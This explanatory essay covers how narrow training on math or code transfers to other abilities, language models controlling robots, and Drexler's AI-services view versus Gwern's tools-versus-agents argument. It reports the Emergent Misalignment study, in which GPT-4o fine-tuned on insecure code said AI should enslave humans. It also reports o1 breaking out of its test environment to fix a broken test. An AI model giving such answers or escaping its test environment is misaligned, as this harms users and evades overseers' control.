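GPT-3 and Veo were trained on a wide variety of material. To test whether skill in one subject carries over to others, researchers have trained models further on mathematics alone and then retested them on other tasks.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated over 20 models tuned for reasoning. Its Transferability Index is positive if a model's other scores rise along with its mathematics scores and negative if they fall. The other tests covered science questions, programming and planning, as well as tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models improved in every subject, but most of those that were good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects.

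These models differed in many ways, so the study also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. The model improved at other subjects with reinforcement learning but often lost general abilities with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain the losses.

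*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared five ways of teaching mathematics to language models. Continued next-word training on mathematical text helped somewhat with general reasoning. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions helped little and often did harm, whereas long solutions and reinforcement learning helped considerably. The improvement may come less from knowledge of mathematics than from a habit of working in steps and checking them, which short solutions barely show.

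Training on computer code can also improve language models at tasks other than coding. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights with and without code in the training data. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to at most about 54 for reasoning and 52 for general knowledge.

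Narrow training can also cause unwanted behavior outside the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant writes such code, and this affected its answers on other subjects.

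### Unfamiliar games and robots

By late 2026, the best language models had gone through far more reinforcement learning than those in these studies and could do a much wider range of tasks. They could settle open conjectures, as in Adamczewski's test, and play video games whose rules they had to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward, recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it invented, and built its own tools.

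Language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In the November results, the most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 test episodes. Controlling a robot is very different from predicting words, although these models also train on images and on using software tools.

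The significance of such a score depends on what the model controls. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Anthropic concluded that no current language model could control a humanoid without such a controller. The language model interprets the scene and plans what to do, while a specialized system controls the walking.

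### Was a language model ever a specialist?

There is a good case that language models were never specialized in the way a drawing chip was. People write about almost everything they do, so a collection of web pages contains recipes, proofs, legal advice, computer programs and commentary on chess games. A model can predict all of this text well only if it has learned something about each of these subjects. On this view, translation was part of GPT-3's training from the start, although nobody had labelled it.

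This objection seems mostly right for language models, whose training task is narrow in form but very broad in content. GPUs were different, because in 1999 both their operations and their data came from graphics. But the objection can go too far. Developers had much the same text before 2019 and still built separate systems for translation, summaries and answering questions. It was a discovery that one predictor could replace them, even if the reason now looks obvious.

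The video results fit the objection fairly well. Veo also trained on an enormous variety of material, and its successes seem to follow what people film. It separated objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect), possibly because many videos use green screens. Wiedemer and colleagues got better results when they turned abstract puzzles into realistic scenes. Maps of distance, which Veo could not draw, are rare in ordinary videos. But few people film the edges of a photograph turning black, and Veo could do that almost every time, so it must have combined things it had learned separately.

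Additional training on mathematics is a harder test of whether benefits spread to other tasks, because this training really is narrow. Depending on the method, other abilities sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. But the models had already been trained broadly, so these experiments don't show how a model trained only on mathematics would perform.

The network that Lu and colleagues trained only to remember strings of bits is the nearest thing here to a pure specialist. It scored 6 points higher than a network with random weights on the digit task, about 1 point higher on each of three other tasks, and 1.5 points lower on the protein task. AlphaZero's chess network was also no use for Go. This evidence suggests that broad ability comes mainly from broad training data, and that excelling at one narrow job contributes little by itself.

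### Many services or one agent?

Even if specialized AI systems don't become general by themselves, the people who build and buy them might push them that way. Two writers reached nearly opposite conclusions about this before GPT-3 existed.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could do everything people do without any single system that does everything. He called this comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and a complex service coordinates simpler ones. AI can gradually take over the tasks involved in developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence" and describes the whole collection of services.

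Drexler used translation to distinguish knowledge from action. An excellent machine translator needs to know about history, chemistry and psychology, but its only job is to turn one text into another. The more strictly developers optimize it for quality and cost, the less it will do beyond that job. He considered agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions in the world, optional products. He saw little reason to build an agent that freely rewrites itself, since a collection of services could provide everything it would be good for.

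The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only give advice, which he calls tools, will lose out to AIs that act. Part of his argument is economic. If an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to check it, even an infinitely fast AI can only halve the total time, so the person holds the AI back more as it improves. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

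Acting also makes a system better at learning. Suppose a program has to find a boundary somewhere between 0 and 1, and can test any point to learn which side of the boundary it is on. With points chosen at random, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. If it can choose each point itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern finds the same advantage in choosing training data, deciding how long to work on a problem and looking things up. He adds that an agent can always decide just to give advice, so the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. That holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't account for the harm the agent's mistakes might do.

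They are partly arguing about different properties, because a system can be broad without being an agent, or be an agent without being broad. GPT-3 could attempt almost any written task, but all it did was continue text. An AlphaZero network chose actions, but only in one game.

Drexler's report has held up less well on breadth than Gwern's essay has. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, points out that he did not discuss foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many jobs. In the essay's hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion, and automation spreads quickly across many tasks instead of proceeding one at a time. The essay still predicts some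 specialization, since a small translation model is cheaper to run than one that could manage a company. But most services would be built from a few base models and could inherit their faults.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objected that the essay still conceded too much to Drexler. The reader argued that the field could have become a world of modular services but had instead produced three big labs with three big models, whose copies all shared the same memories and largely the same values. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 did not coordinate with its copies or pursue long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service".

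Drexler has since claimed that the way people build with these models supports his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that multi-component systems have become dominant and that most so-called agents carry out assigned tasks without long-term goals of their own. Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. The robot tests also fit Drexler's view, because the general model in them depends on a specialized controller. Still, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer of his work, says he leaves some matters open, including the trend towards very big models and the question of when people would want agents.

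People on Gwern's side can cite the products that developers are selling. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, argues that companies build agents because users want them, and that training a model to solve harder problems makes it behave more like an agent anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. GPT-6 Astra's note-taking and tool-building are the kinds of actions that Gwern expected to make a system more capable.

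Gwern's argument about learning has held up in a weaker form. Language models got most of their breadth from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no actions, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. Gwern allows for this order, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something.

The economic argument is harder to settle. Drexler agreed that speed could lead people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and war to AI. He thought they would keep the strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and speed matters less, leaving time to evaluate advice. But tactical and strategic decisions become harder to separate as tasks grow longer. A programming job that runs for many hours is still a bounded service in his sense, with a specification and an end, yet the model makes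 many decisions that no person reviews.
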